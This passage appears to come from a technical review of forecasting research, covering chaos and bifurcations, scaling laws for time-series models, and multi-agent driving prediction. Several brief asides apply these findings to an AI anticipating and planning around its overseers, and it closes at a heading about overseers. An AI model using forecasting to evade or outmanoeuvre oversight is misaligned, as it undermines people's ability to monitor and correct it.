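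This would be an extraordinary result, but there are reasons to wait for a replication. Much of the weather a place will have in five days is still far away, so three weeks of local readings contain little information about it. The competing networks were also weak baselines, because they trained on at most 0.5% of the available station data. The published comparison is only with other neural networks, not with the forecasts that weather services issue. And since five days is well inside the ten-day range, the test is little evidence of whether AI can extend the limit.

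### Conditions that the training data did not cover

Each system discussed so far stayed within one regime, a range of conditions in which its behaviour remains qualitatively the same. A planner may also need to know what happens outside that range, for example if the load on a power grid rises above any previous level. Two studies from 2026 tested whether transformers can forecast past a bifurcation, the point at which behaviour changes qualitatively, and reached opposite conclusions.

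In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai simulated a food chain, a power system, a laser pulse in an optical cavity and a flame front. In each system, chaotic fluctuations eventually stop if a control parameter passes a threshold. The predators in the food chain die out, for example, and the voltage in the power system drops sharply. The researchers trained transformers on three safe values of the parameter in each system, such as 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the food chain, where the threshold is 0.99976. The models predicted the next state from recent states and the parameter, then used their own predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

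With the parameter set to 1.0, the transformers predicted continued oscillation, while reservoir computers trained on the same three parameter values predicted the collapse. A reservoir computer is a network with fixed random connections whose state feeds back into itself, and training adjusts only its output weights. The ones tested had at most a thousand nodes and trained in seconds.

To find where each model placed the threshold, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai raised the parameter step by step until the forecast collapsed. The reservoir computers predicted a collapse in 94% of runs on the flame front and in every run on the other three systems, at values close to the true thresholds. According to the paper's tables, the transformers predicted a collapse in 38% of runs on the food chain, 30% on the flame front, one run in a thousand on the power system and none on the laser, although Zhai, Grebogi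 and Lai write that the transformers never did. In the food chain runs that predicted a collapse, the transformers put the threshold at 1.15 on average, which is 0.16 beyond the last training value, while the true threshold is only 0.01 beyond it. On the flame front, their average was 200.33, fairly close to the true value of 200.04.

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reports much better results on the logistic map. When $r$ is between 2 and 3, the map settles on a single value. It alternates between two values just above 3, cycles through four from about 3.449 and eight from about 3.544, and keeps doubling until it becomes chaotic at around 3.57. The gaps between these doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant.

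The researchers trained a transformer with 8,304 parameters on short runs with $r$ between 2 and 3. They then gave it larger values of $r$ and let it run on its own predictions. As $r$ increased, the length of the predicted cycle doubled seven times, reaching 128 values. The last two gaps in $r$ between successive doublings were 0.00091968 and 0.00019699, a ratio of 4.6687.

That match is less impressive than it looks, because every smooth map with a single rounded, parabola-like hump approaches the same ratio. When the researchers tested a map with a flatter, fourth-power top, their transformer still learned a parabola-like top and produced only one of the six doublings they had confirmed in the true map. A plain neural network without attention matched the transformer on the logistic map, also with seven doublings and a ratio of 4.6683.

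The transformer also placed the doublings at the wrong values of $r$. The first came at $r = 2.969$, inside the training range, where the true map still settles on one value. At $r = 3.5$ the true map cycles through four values, but the transformer's version cycles through eight. At $r = 3.9$ the true map is chaotic, but the transformer settled into a cycle of three. Someone relying on it would have known what kind of changes to expect, but not the exact values of $r$ at which they occur.

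In the same paper's tests on the Lorenz system, the results depended heavily on the training range. None of eight test runs showed the switching between two wings that is typical of Lorenz chaos when the control parameter was below about 13.9 in training, but all eight did when it was between 13.9 and 24.1. In that higher range, the system can behave chaotically for a long time before it settles, so the transformer may have trained on short stretches of chaotic motion, despite the paper's title.

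### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Collapse experiments | Logistic-map experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change to predict | Chaos ends in a collapse or a regular wave | A steady value gives way to cycles, then chaos |
| Parameter values in training | Three per system | Any value from 2 to 3 |
| Training runs | 500,000 points per value | Five or six steps on average, from random starting points |
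| Size of the transformer | A few million parameters | 8,304 parameters |
| Past states in the input | Up to 512 | One in the main test |
| How the parameter enters | Attached to every state | As a separate token |

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai tested some of these differences. They repeated the training on three of the systems with 21 to 31 parameter values, and the transformers still didn't predict the collapse. Changing the model's size didn't help either, although the smallest version, with about 670,000 parameters, was some 80 times larger than the logistic-map transformer.

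It is unclear how the number of past states a model receives affects its forecasts. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, transformers matched the true map's cycles in 73.7% of cases when given four past states, but only 24.5% when given 255. The training sequences were much shorter than 255 steps, though, so the drop may only reflect the unfamiliar input length.

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai's preferred explanation is a conjecture, which they call heuristic. A reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system, so changing the parameter can destroy its attractor just as it destroys the real system's. A transformer computes the next value from a window of past values and has no such internal state. The researchers suggest that it learns the parameter only as a mild adjustment to the size or speed of the oscillations. The logistic-map results rule out the strongest version of this idea, since a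 transformer did forecast across a bifurcation. A weaker version, limited to long windows, remains possible because attention has little to do except bring in the parameter when the input contains a single past state.

Another conjecture concerns how the parameter enters the model. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* discusses this difference and describes a fair test, but doesn't report running one. The test would keep the network, data and training the same and change only the parameter's place in the input.

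The kind of change may matter more than any of these factors. Near its steady value, the logistic map multiplies a small deviation by $2 - r$ at every step. At $r = 2.5$ the factor is $-0.5$, so the deviation changes sign and halves; at $r = 2.9$ it is $-0.9$, and the deviation shrinks much more slowly. The first period doubling happens when the factor passes $-1$ and deviations start to grow. The training data therefore contain a clear trend towards the bifurcation, and a model that continues the trend smoothly will cross it at roughly the right place. The food chain, by contrast, collapses when its chaotic attractor grows until it touches the edge of the region from which the system returns to the attractor. Long runs on the attractor may contain little sign of where that edge is, though they must contain some, because the reservoir computers found the threshold from the same three parameter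 values. Neither study separates this explanation from the others.

Pretraining on many systems has not solved the problem so far. When Zhai, Grebogi and Lai gave the pretrained model Panda a stretch of the food chain's history, it forecast several cycles accurately but could not reliably detect the collapse. A planner who relied on such a model could get accurate forecasts until conditions changed, with no warning that the next forecast would be wrong.

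### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Better models will presumably close some of these gaps, but Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence. They define this as a mind with any amount of computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Quantum uncertainty would leave some error in its measurements of the present, however good its instruments. A chaotic system amplifies that error until it affects events on a human scale, sometimes surprisingly quickly. How far ahead the mind can forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of its measurements, so beyond some point extra intelligence hardly improves the forecast.

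Heninger and Johnson think the argument may extend to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it is not known whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences into different behaviour. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

The usual reply is that these physical limits on forecasting are real but don't protect anyone. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter pointed out that an expert pinball player doesn't forecast the ball's whole path, but keeps the ball where the next shot is controllable and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. Another wrote that a capable system asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on unpredictable facts. A sailor who can't forecast the wind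 three weeks ahead can still take a boat that copes with any wind.

Feedback strengthens this reply. Suppose a planner can measure a chaotic system once every Lyapunov time and start each new forecast with an error of 0.001. The error then never gets much above 0.0027, however long the plan runs. If the planner can also act on the system, it can exploit that system's sensitivity, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

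Other commenters in the LessWrong discussion replied that such control lasts only as long as the planner keeps intervening. Other agents may also be able to correct a small push before it grows, or make themselves unpredictable by basing their decisions on random numbers that the planner can't influence.

Chaos therefore rules out plans in which an agent acts once and relies on a long chain of chaotic events to produce an exact result. It limits plans much less if they rely on predictable processes or if the agent can correct them along the way. However, each correction requires an AI model planning around an overseer to observe and act again, and the overseer can log both the observation and the action.

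## How forecast accuracy grows with model size, history and data

Zero-shot models still fall well short of the limit that chaos sets, so larger models, longer histories and more training data could improve forecasts. *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024) reported the first evidence that forecasting error falls as a power law with model size, training data and computation, as it does for language models. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) examined whether such laws also hold on data unlike the training data. Both studies focused on training resources, so they left open how a model's size and the history it receives when forecasting jointly affect accuracy.

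### One formula for 21 models

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 21 released models with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters on 23 forecasting tasks. The tasks came from 15 datasets, including electricity demand, river flow, road traffic and births, with readings taken at intervals ranging from five minutes to a week. Each model received histories of 128 to 8,192 steps, as far as its design allowed, and forecast up to 720 steps ahead. The researchers averaged the results from 18,768 combinations of model, task, history length and forecast horizon into 1,070 points.

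Their error measure, $R$, compares a model with a seasonal naive forecast, which simply repeats the last season. For hourly electricity demand, that means forecasting that tomorrow will look like today, hour by hour. $R$ is the model's average scaled error divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a model with $R = 1$ is no better than repetition and one with $R = 0.7$ has 30% less error. The fitted law is

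$$\log R = 0.966 + 0.0429\log H - 0.362\log L - 0.00185\log N\log L + 0.0222(\log L)^2,$$

where $H$ is the horizon in steps, $L$ is the length of the history, $N$ is the number of parameters in millions, and the logarithms are natural.

The constant 0.966 sets the overall level. The horizon term raises $R$ by about 3% each time the horizon doubles. This means the models lose some of their advantage over the seasonal naive forecast, but it doesn't show how fast their own errors grow, because the seasonal naive forecast's error also depends on the horizon. The negative term in $\log L$ represents the benefit of a longer history, and the squared term makes that benefit shrink as the history grows. Model size appears only in the product $\log N \log L$, so increasing model size helps more when the history is longer.

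For a horizon of 96 steps, the formula gives these values of $R$:

| Length of history | 4 million parameters | 100 million | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 512 steps | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 steps | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 8,192 steps | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A model with 4 million parameters and 512 steps of history does better than one with 2.5 billion parameters and 128 steps. But the benefit of history runs out. Setting the slope with respect to $\log L$ to zero gives the length at which more history stops helping:

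$$L_\star = \exp\left(\frac{0.362 + 0.00185\log N}{2 \times 0.0222}\right).$$

This is about 4,200 steps, or 175 days of hourly readings, for a model with 100 million parameters. It rises only from about 3,700 steps at 4 million parameters to 4,800 at 2.5 billion. Direct measurements on eight models and 12 tasks with enough data at every length are consistent with this. Lengthening the history from 1,024 to 2,048 steps cut the error by 3.5% on average, and lengthening it again to 4,096 cut it by another 1.3%. Histories longer than that made the forecasts slightly worse.

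### What a larger model gains

At a history of 2,048 steps, going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters changes $\log R$ by

$$-0.00185 \times \log 2048 \times \log 625 \approx -0.091,$$

which lowers the predicted error by about 9%. Each doubling of the model's size contributes about 1%.

Even this modest figure is uncertain. When Dai, Liu and colleagues resampled the datasets, the 95% interval for the size coefficient ran from 0.0009 to 0.0032, which corresponds to a fall of 4% to 15%. They also fitted a version of the formula without model size, which matched the 1,070 points slightly better than the full formula (an average error of 9.96%, compared with 10.13%) but did slightly worse on other data. So size does seem to help, but its effect is small compared with the other differences between models and tasks.

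The strictest test of the law used Toto 2.0, a family of five models from the monitoring company Datadog. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026, *Toto 2.0*) tuned the training settings on a small model with 10 million parameters and reused them for all five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion. Dai, Liu and colleagues refitted the law to only the other 16 models in their data, which have at most 500 million parameters, and used it to predict Toto's errors. The predictions were off by 11.5% on average for individual combinations of size, history and horizon. After averaging over horizons, they were off by 1.09% with 2,048 steps of history and 1.50% with 4,096.

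The averaged curves are nearly flat, which makes the law's small errors on them less impressive. If forecast error falls by 9% across the five model sizes, a horizontal line at the right height would miss the curve by only about 3% on average. The law's errors were smaller than that, even for models about five times larger than any used to fit it.

Khwaja and colleagues' own results show a similar flattening. On GIFT-Eval, Toto's average rank among forecasting models (lower is better) improved from 26.8 at 22 million parameters to 21.4 at 313 million, but only to 20.3 at 2.5 billion. On TIME, a benchmark built from fresh datasets, the model with 313 million parameters beat the one with a billion. The three largest models were also trained on about 50% more data than the two smallest, so the gains can't be attributed to size alone.

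Model size made a more visible difference in very long forecasts. Khwaja and colleagues gave the models an artificial signal made of three overlapping waves and had them forecast up to 8,192 further steps. The smallest model's forecast went flat or noisy, while the two largest continued the pattern. Even the largest lost some structure that a properly fitted seasonal model would have preserved.

A well-designed small model can forecast as accurately as much larger ones. *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 2.6 million parameters that mostly uses convolutions and recurrent layers instead of attention. On the 21 GIFT-Eval datasets with long series, its average error was 0.691, compared with 0.700 for TimesFM-2.5, which has 200 million parameters, and 0.701 for a model with 1.5 billion. It was still less accurate than larger models on short series.

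The law has no term for training data, and the developers of the 21 models made very different choices about it. Khwaja and colleagues searched for the best mixture and settled on 42.5% Datadog's own measurements, such as processor use and response times, and 57.5% synthetic series, with no public data. They had not expected this result and have no principled explanation for it. Panda gained more from new chaotic systems than from further runs of familiar ones. Both findings suggest that the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

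### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

A forecaster may need thousands of past values to learn the rule that a series follows. For example, if each value is 0.3 times the previous one plus noise, a forecaster that knows the factor 0.3 needs only the latest value, but estimating that factor takes many past values. Dai, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the series stores such a rule in its weights, whereas a frozen pretrained model has to work it out from the context every time.

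They tested this with pairs of artificial series, one with a positive factor and one with a negative factor. The last 96 values were identical in both series, so a model could identify the rule only from earlier values. For a factor of 0.3 or −0.3, lengthening the history from 96 to 2,048 values cut the error of TimesFM 2.5 from 0.32 to 0.13, and Chronos-2 improved about as much. When each value instead depended on the one eight steps earlier, the error of Chronos-2 fell only from 0.34 to 0.26, and the difference between its forecasts for the two rules was about 13% of the correct difference. A statistical procedure that was given the type of rule and had to infer only its sign needed no more than 512 values to get the error below 0.001, so the pretrained models used only part of the information in the history.

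Interventions inside the models support the distinction. When the researchers swapped the weights of small models trained on opposite rules, the forecasts moved towards the other rule in all 54 comparisons. In the frozen TimesFM 2.5, they erased the internal trace of the longer history at one layer. Replacing it with a trace from other series that followed the same rule undid about 42% of the damage.

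The levelling-off near 4,200 steps may therefore be partly a weakness of current models. PatchTST, a transformer trained separately for each task, kept improving up to 8,192 steps of training history, with $R$ falling from 0.885 to 0.833. The pretrained models were still more accurate on average, but their lead shrank. Further training on the task also made TimesFM 2.5 less dependent on long context. Cutting the context from 512 values to 96 raised $R$ by 0.24 before this training and by only 0.08 after it. By the same logic, a model trained on records of an overseer's checks would need much less history at the time of use than one given those records only in its context.

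### Can one model forecast everything?

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the search for a universal forecasting model rests on a category error. (Xilin Dai is also the first author of the scaling-law paper.) A spike in a share price has nothing to do with a spike in a heart recording, whereas a word keeps some of its meaning from one text to the next. They expect a model trained on everything to fall back on generic smoothing, because the rules of different fields conflict. They also think the numbers alone cannot show which rules apply. In their example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be a randomly drifting price or a machine approaching a set value of 10.

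The example doesn't quite work, because the steps shrink from the start under the machine's equation, so a series that began 1, 2 would continue 2.9, 3.7, 4.4. Five exact readings would distinguish the two, and a longer history would help if the readings were noisy. The experiments with positive and negative factors show that pretrained models can make such distinctions, though imperfectly.

Their point about outside interventions is harder to answer. If a policy change alters a series and the history contains no sign of it, no model of any size can forecast the change from the history alone. They propose scoring models by time to recovery, the number of steps after such a break until the error returns to its earlier average. This score would be more informative than average error for forecasts of an overseer who keeps revising the checks.

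Other critics doubt that pretraining is worthwhile. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tuned a linear autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of past values, with at most 513 parameters. Its average error on seven datasets was 0.551, compared with 0.550 for a pretrained model with 385 million parameters and 0.538 for the best pretrained model. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that even after further training on the task, large models did not consistently beat small dedicated ones by enough to justify their size.

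Later comparisons are more favourable to pretrained models. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) gave conventional methods between 2% and 100% of the training data on 30 datasets. The best pretrained model beat them at every amount on 16 datasets. On the other 14, a conventional method caught up once it had enough data, in one case only 21 data points. Pretrained models were the right choice for short seasonal series with little history.

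Test data that has leaked into training sets complicates all such comparisons. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count in which only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models were absent from every model's training data. The scaling law's tasks include electricity datasets that, according to Khwaja and colleagues, have been in training collections for years. Larger models might do better on these partly because they have memorized more of the data. Toto 2.0 is stronger evidence that size itself helps, because its base models were trained on no public data.

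Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They tested TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, present it as well ahead of other models on major benchmarks. On every type of series, its error over 12 steps was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. Every conventional method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one type. But a conventional method was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series that matched the method's assumptions, once it had four or more seasons of history. TimesFM-3 also became less reliable further ahead. At steps 25 to 48, it forecast a decline in a growth process that had in fact levelled off.

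A general model is therefore a good default for someone who knows little about a series, but a specialised method can still beat it when its assumptions fit the series and there is enough history.

### Language models that reason and search

If the formula held indefinitely, halving the error at 2,048 steps through size alone would take about $10^{21}$ times as many parameters, so larger models that read only numbers are unlikely to become dramatically better at extending routine series. They may still remove much of the avoidable error, because part of the total is noise that no model can remove, and the formula does not separate the two. If noise made up 80% of a small model's error, a 9% fall in total error would remove almost half of the avoidable part.

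The curve is a poor guide to how well general language models forecast, because they can also use information from outside the series. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) cites evidence that text helps most when it contains information that can't be inferred from the numbers, such as a future event. Suppose a company announces in a memo that it will double its audits starting Monday. A numerical forecaster with years of audit logs would miss the change, but a language model that read the memo could predict it.

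On Context is Key, a benchmark that supplies relevant text with each series, language models have improved much faster from one generation to the next than the scaling law would suggest. *TimeBraid* (2026) reports an error of 0.257 for GPT-4o and 0.145 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 44%. However, this error measure differs from the one used in the scaling law, and the models differ in much more than size. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a lower error than either model, at 0.110, while GPT-5.4-mini had a higher error than GPT-4o, at 0.277.

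Finding the right text is harder. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) set 279 tasks in which an agent had to search a collection of documents before forecasting. Many of the documents were misleading, such as those describing the right place at the wrong time. Forecasts improved substantially when the forecaster received the correct evidence. But most of the search agents found less than 5% of that evidence, more than 70% of their citations pointed to misleading documents, and the material they retrieved sometimes made forecasts worse than using no text.

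## Predicting and planning among several moving agents

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to one another, so forecasting one usually means forecasting several at once. Driving is the best-measured case of this problem because self-driving car companies have recorded enormous amounts of traffic and can check a forecast within seconds.

### How a joint forecast works

Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends and each is equally likely to go first. A marginal forecast treats the cars separately and gives each a 50% chance of going. Drawing each car's move independently from these forecasts sends both cars onto the bridge a quarter of the time and leaves both waiting another quarter. A joint forecast covers both cars together, so it can put nearly all its probability on the outcomes in which one goes and the other waits.

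*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that marginal forecasts are simpler and have been more popular in competitions, but newer competitions include joint tasks. In *MDG*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on eight-second forecasts of recorded traffic. The paths predicted by a marginal model had a collision rate of 10.0%, compared with 4.4% for their own joint model.

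*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of joint forecasting. It comes from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, and uses a transformer with two parts. The encoder takes in the shape of the road, the recent state of the traffic lights, and the past positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users, and computes an internal description of the scene. The decoder then predicts how road users will move, in half-second steps. At each step it assigns a probability to each movement in a fixed list for every modelled road user, and the software draws one movement for each of them. These movements become part of the history for the next step, just as each new word does in a language model.

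The probability of a whole future is therefore a product over all steps and all road users. Each factor is the probability of one road user's next movement, given the scene and everyone's earlier movements:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M} p\left(a_t^m \mid A_{<t},\, S\right).$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the movement of road user $m$ at step $t$, $A_t$ is the set of all movements at that step, and $A_{<t}$ is all movements at earlier steps. Baniodeh and colleagues modelled eight road users over 22 steps.

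Within a single step, the model samples each agent's movement independently, so both cars at the bridge may start to move in the same half-second. At the next step, each car's probabilities take the other's movement into account, so one of them will probably brake, which is also how real drivers often settle who goes first.

### Waymo's scaling study

The training data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix. In each example, the model received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets. Within a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer examples, so they looked for the model size that gave the lowest error at each budget.

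The best model size grew as computation to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as computation to the power 0.44. Ten times as much computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times larger and 2.8 times as many examples. (These multiply to nearly 12 instead of 10, but the exponents are uncertain by 0.08 and 0.06, which covers the difference.)

The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. They also point out that uneventful driving dominates the data, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the rarer manoeuvres. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, for example, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) classified more than 8,000 hours of driving data from the chipmaker NVIDIA as 91.8% lane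 keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

The forecasting error in Waymo's study fell roughly as a power of computation, but the curve bent towards a floor. A formula with a constant fitted much better:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty.$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $C$ is the computation, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. If $L_\infty$ reflects real unpredictability, no model could get below it without better information about the scene.

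The floor could also be an artefact of the data. Each example lasts 16 seconds and starts only 1.5 seconds after the previous one from the same recording, so the 541 million examples come from about 60 million recordings. The models also received only basic descriptions of road users, such as position, speed and size, without cues like a driver's glance or a pedestrian's wave. Baniodeh and colleagues think the overlap, the basic inputs and the limited amount of data are the most likely causes of the floor, but they didn't test this. Their curve is therefore weak evidence that traffic forecasts are close to the limit of human predictability.

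In a smaller experiment, researchers removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data and asked the models to predict it. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of data on other road users were worth two to three miles of data on the Waymo car itself. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well learning from other road users would work with data from elsewhere.

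### Cars, pedestrians and cyclists

Baniodeh and colleagues found that the Waymo car was easier to predict than other vehicles, and that its forecasts improved faster as computation increased. They attribute the lower error to the car's own position being fully observed and free of the sensor noise that affects measurements of other vehicles. They also fitted curves for pedestrians and cyclists, but don't rank these against cars in their discussion.

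Any ranking of road users by how hard they are to forecast would depend on the measure. A pedestrian's next movement may be harder to guess than a car's, because a pedestrian can stop or turn around within a second, while a car has to follow the road and can't turn on the spot. But a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only about 11 metres in eight seconds, while a car at 14 metres per second covers 112. A forecast that gets the speed wrong by 10% therefore misplaces the pedestrian by about one metre and the car by 11. Waymo's forecasting benchmark allows for this by accepting larger errors for faster road users and for times further ahead. Cyclists are hard to place on either measure, since they can ride with the cars or among the pedestrians.

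Published errors also tend to be smaller than those a planner would face. Many benchmarks let a model submit several possible futures and score only the one closest to what happened, but a planner has to act before it knows which one that will be. Huang and colleagues reported that their one-step forecasts had an average error of 1.95 metres for the best of six futures, compared with 2.76 metres for all six.

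### From sampled futures to a plan

Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained their forecasting models further to plan for the Waymo car alone, given a rough route. The car then drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Every tenth of a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths for the car, and the software chose one for it to follow until the next choice.

The chosen path $y^*$ is the one that minimises

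$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} d(y_i, y_j) \;-\; \alpha\left(g(y_i) - \bar g\right),$$

where $d$ is the average distance between two paths, $g$ is progress along the route, $\bar g$ is the average progress of all 128 paths, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule favours progress. With $\alpha = 0$, the rule picks the path most similar to the others. If 90 paths brake behind a parked van and 38 overtake it, the rule picks a typical braking path. Unlike an average of all the paths, the result is always a path that the model actually sampled.

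A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the failure rate measures imitation as well as safety. Models trained with more computation failed less often, and their failure rate followed a curve much like the one for forecasting error. Earlier studies had often found that good scores on recorded data did not carry over to driving in a simulator. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs, whereas theirs varied only the scale. They also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for failures.

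Plans can improve without better forecasts. On a planning benchmark called nuPlan, Huang and colleagues' planner scored 90.5 out of 100 when the other cars followed recorded paths and 83.9 when they responded to it. A planner that relies on built-in rules scored higher in both conditions, and its score fell only from 92.8 to 92.1.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it, so the car doesn't rely on forecasts alone.

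### How errors compound, and what replanning fixes

Why follow an 11-second plan for only a tenth of a second? Suppose that each half-second step of a forecast adds a new error of 5 centimetres and enlarges the existing error by 10%, because the model treats its own slightly wrong output as fact. After $n$ steps, the error in metres is

$$e_n = 0.05 \times \frac{1.1^n - 1}{0.1}.$$

This comes to about 0.1 metres after one second and 3.6 metres after 11 seconds, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. If the error grew by a steady 0.1 metres each second, it would be 1.1 metres after 11 seconds. A planner that observes the road and makes a new forecast every second never acts on an error much larger than 0.1 metres.

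But a new observation corrects only the forecast. If the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the model still has to steer it back, and a model trained only on recordings of competent human drivers may have seen few examples of this. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained one model only on recordings. They let a second model drive for two seconds at a time in a simulator and trained it to return to the recorded path from wherever it ended up. Both models then drove for six seconds, with different intervals between forecasts. The table gives the share of drives with a collision on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and at a busy junction in Frankfurt.

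| Interval between forecasts | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with recovery training | Frankfurt, recordings only | Frankfurt, with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (no replanning) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 seconds | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 second | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

On nuScenes, replanning every one or two seconds helped both models, but replanning every half-second made both perform worse than not replanning. At the Frankfurt junction, the model trained only on recordings performed worse each time replanning became more frequent. Each new forecast starts from a position partly caused by the model's own errors, so forecasting more often gives it more chances to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths and couldn't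 make way, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road.

Waymo's simulated car replanned every tenth of a second, and its failures still fell with scale. It chose the path most similar to 127 others. This may have kept successive plans more consistent than Yadav and Meisen's method, which follows the path with the highest predicted probability, but neither study tested that possibility. Huang and colleagues found that consistency helps. When their planner started from its previous plan instead of from scratch, its nuPlan score rose from 88.9 to 90.5 with recorded traffic and from 81.3 to 83.9 with responsive traffic.

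### Adapting to a new place from examples

People walk differently on an escalator than in a car park, and a forecaster trained on one may do badly on the other. The usual remedy is further training on data from the new place. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025), in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, instead put examples from the new place in the model's context. Their method, TrajICL, starts much as context parroting does, by looking for the past paths most like the present one:

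1. Compare the pedestrian's last nine positions with the paths of people who walked through the same scene earlier, and select those with the most similar positions and velocities.
2. Give the model these examples, including what each person did next, and have it predict several possible paths for the next 12 time steps.
3. Search again for examples, this time matching the predicted paths as well as the observed one.
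4. Make the final forecast from the new examples.

The method uses a transformer trained on simulated street scenes to combine the examples with the movements of the pedestrian and other people nearby, whereas parroting copies the closest match.

Fujii and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, scoring the best of 20 predicted paths. On JTA, which comes from a virtual world, the examples cut the error at the final position from 1.97 metres to 0.85. Examples chosen at random gave 1.08 metres, so the search accounts for 0.23 metres of the improvement. Full retraining on the same examples gave a lower final error than TrajICL on three of the six datasets, including 0.76 metres on JTA, although the paper's abstract describes TrajICL as outperforming even models with further training.

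TrajICL had a clearer advantage when examples were scarce. With a tenth of the examples, it had the lowest final error on four of the five sets tested. On JTA, its error was 0.96 metres, against 1.09 for the best retrained models. The examples still came from the same scene as the test, so a model forecasting an overseer this way would need records of that particular overseer's past behaviour.

### Simulated road users

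Developers also use joint forecasters to generate the traffic in their simulators. This use tests whether a model can keep a whole scene realistic. In Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark, a model receives one second of history and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo uses those versions to estimate how probable the real recording was. If a car was travelling at about 30 miles per hour at some moment in the recording, and eight of the 32 versions had it at about that speed, the probability for that moment is roughly 0.25. The final score combines such probabilities for speeds, distances between road users, collisions, red-light violations and other features.

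The leading scores are now almost identical. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7867 for its model and 0.7861 for the runner-up. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for a model that only imitates recorded traffic, but lists RLFTSim at 0.7857. The order of the top models therefore depends on which paper's figures one uses.

It is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because the real road users could have behaved differently from the same starting point. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the plateau may partly reflect flaws in the score. Their model scored 0.92 for keeping to the road and traffic lights, 0.81 for interactions and only 0.49 for motion, such as speed and acceleration. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since leaving the road is a rare yes-or-no event and speed has many possible values. Still,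 the gap suggests that these models predict roughly where traffic will go much better than exactly how fast it will move.

Other tests show larger differences between models. The Waymo score covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also checks every moving road user for collisions and rule violations. On nuPlan, *AutoWorld* reports a collision rate of 8.1% for its simulated traffic, compared with 23.9% for the next-best method. Even 8.1% is well above the rate in real traffic, where collisions almost never happen within a few seconds.

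Ahmadi and colleagues also tested different rewards for further training. Rewarding the model for staying close to the recorded paths left its realism unchanged, while rewarding it for matching the overall pattern of real behaviour made it slightly more realistic. They explain that once a simulated driver is in a dangerous situation, abruptly returning to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

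### What doesn't carry over to overseers

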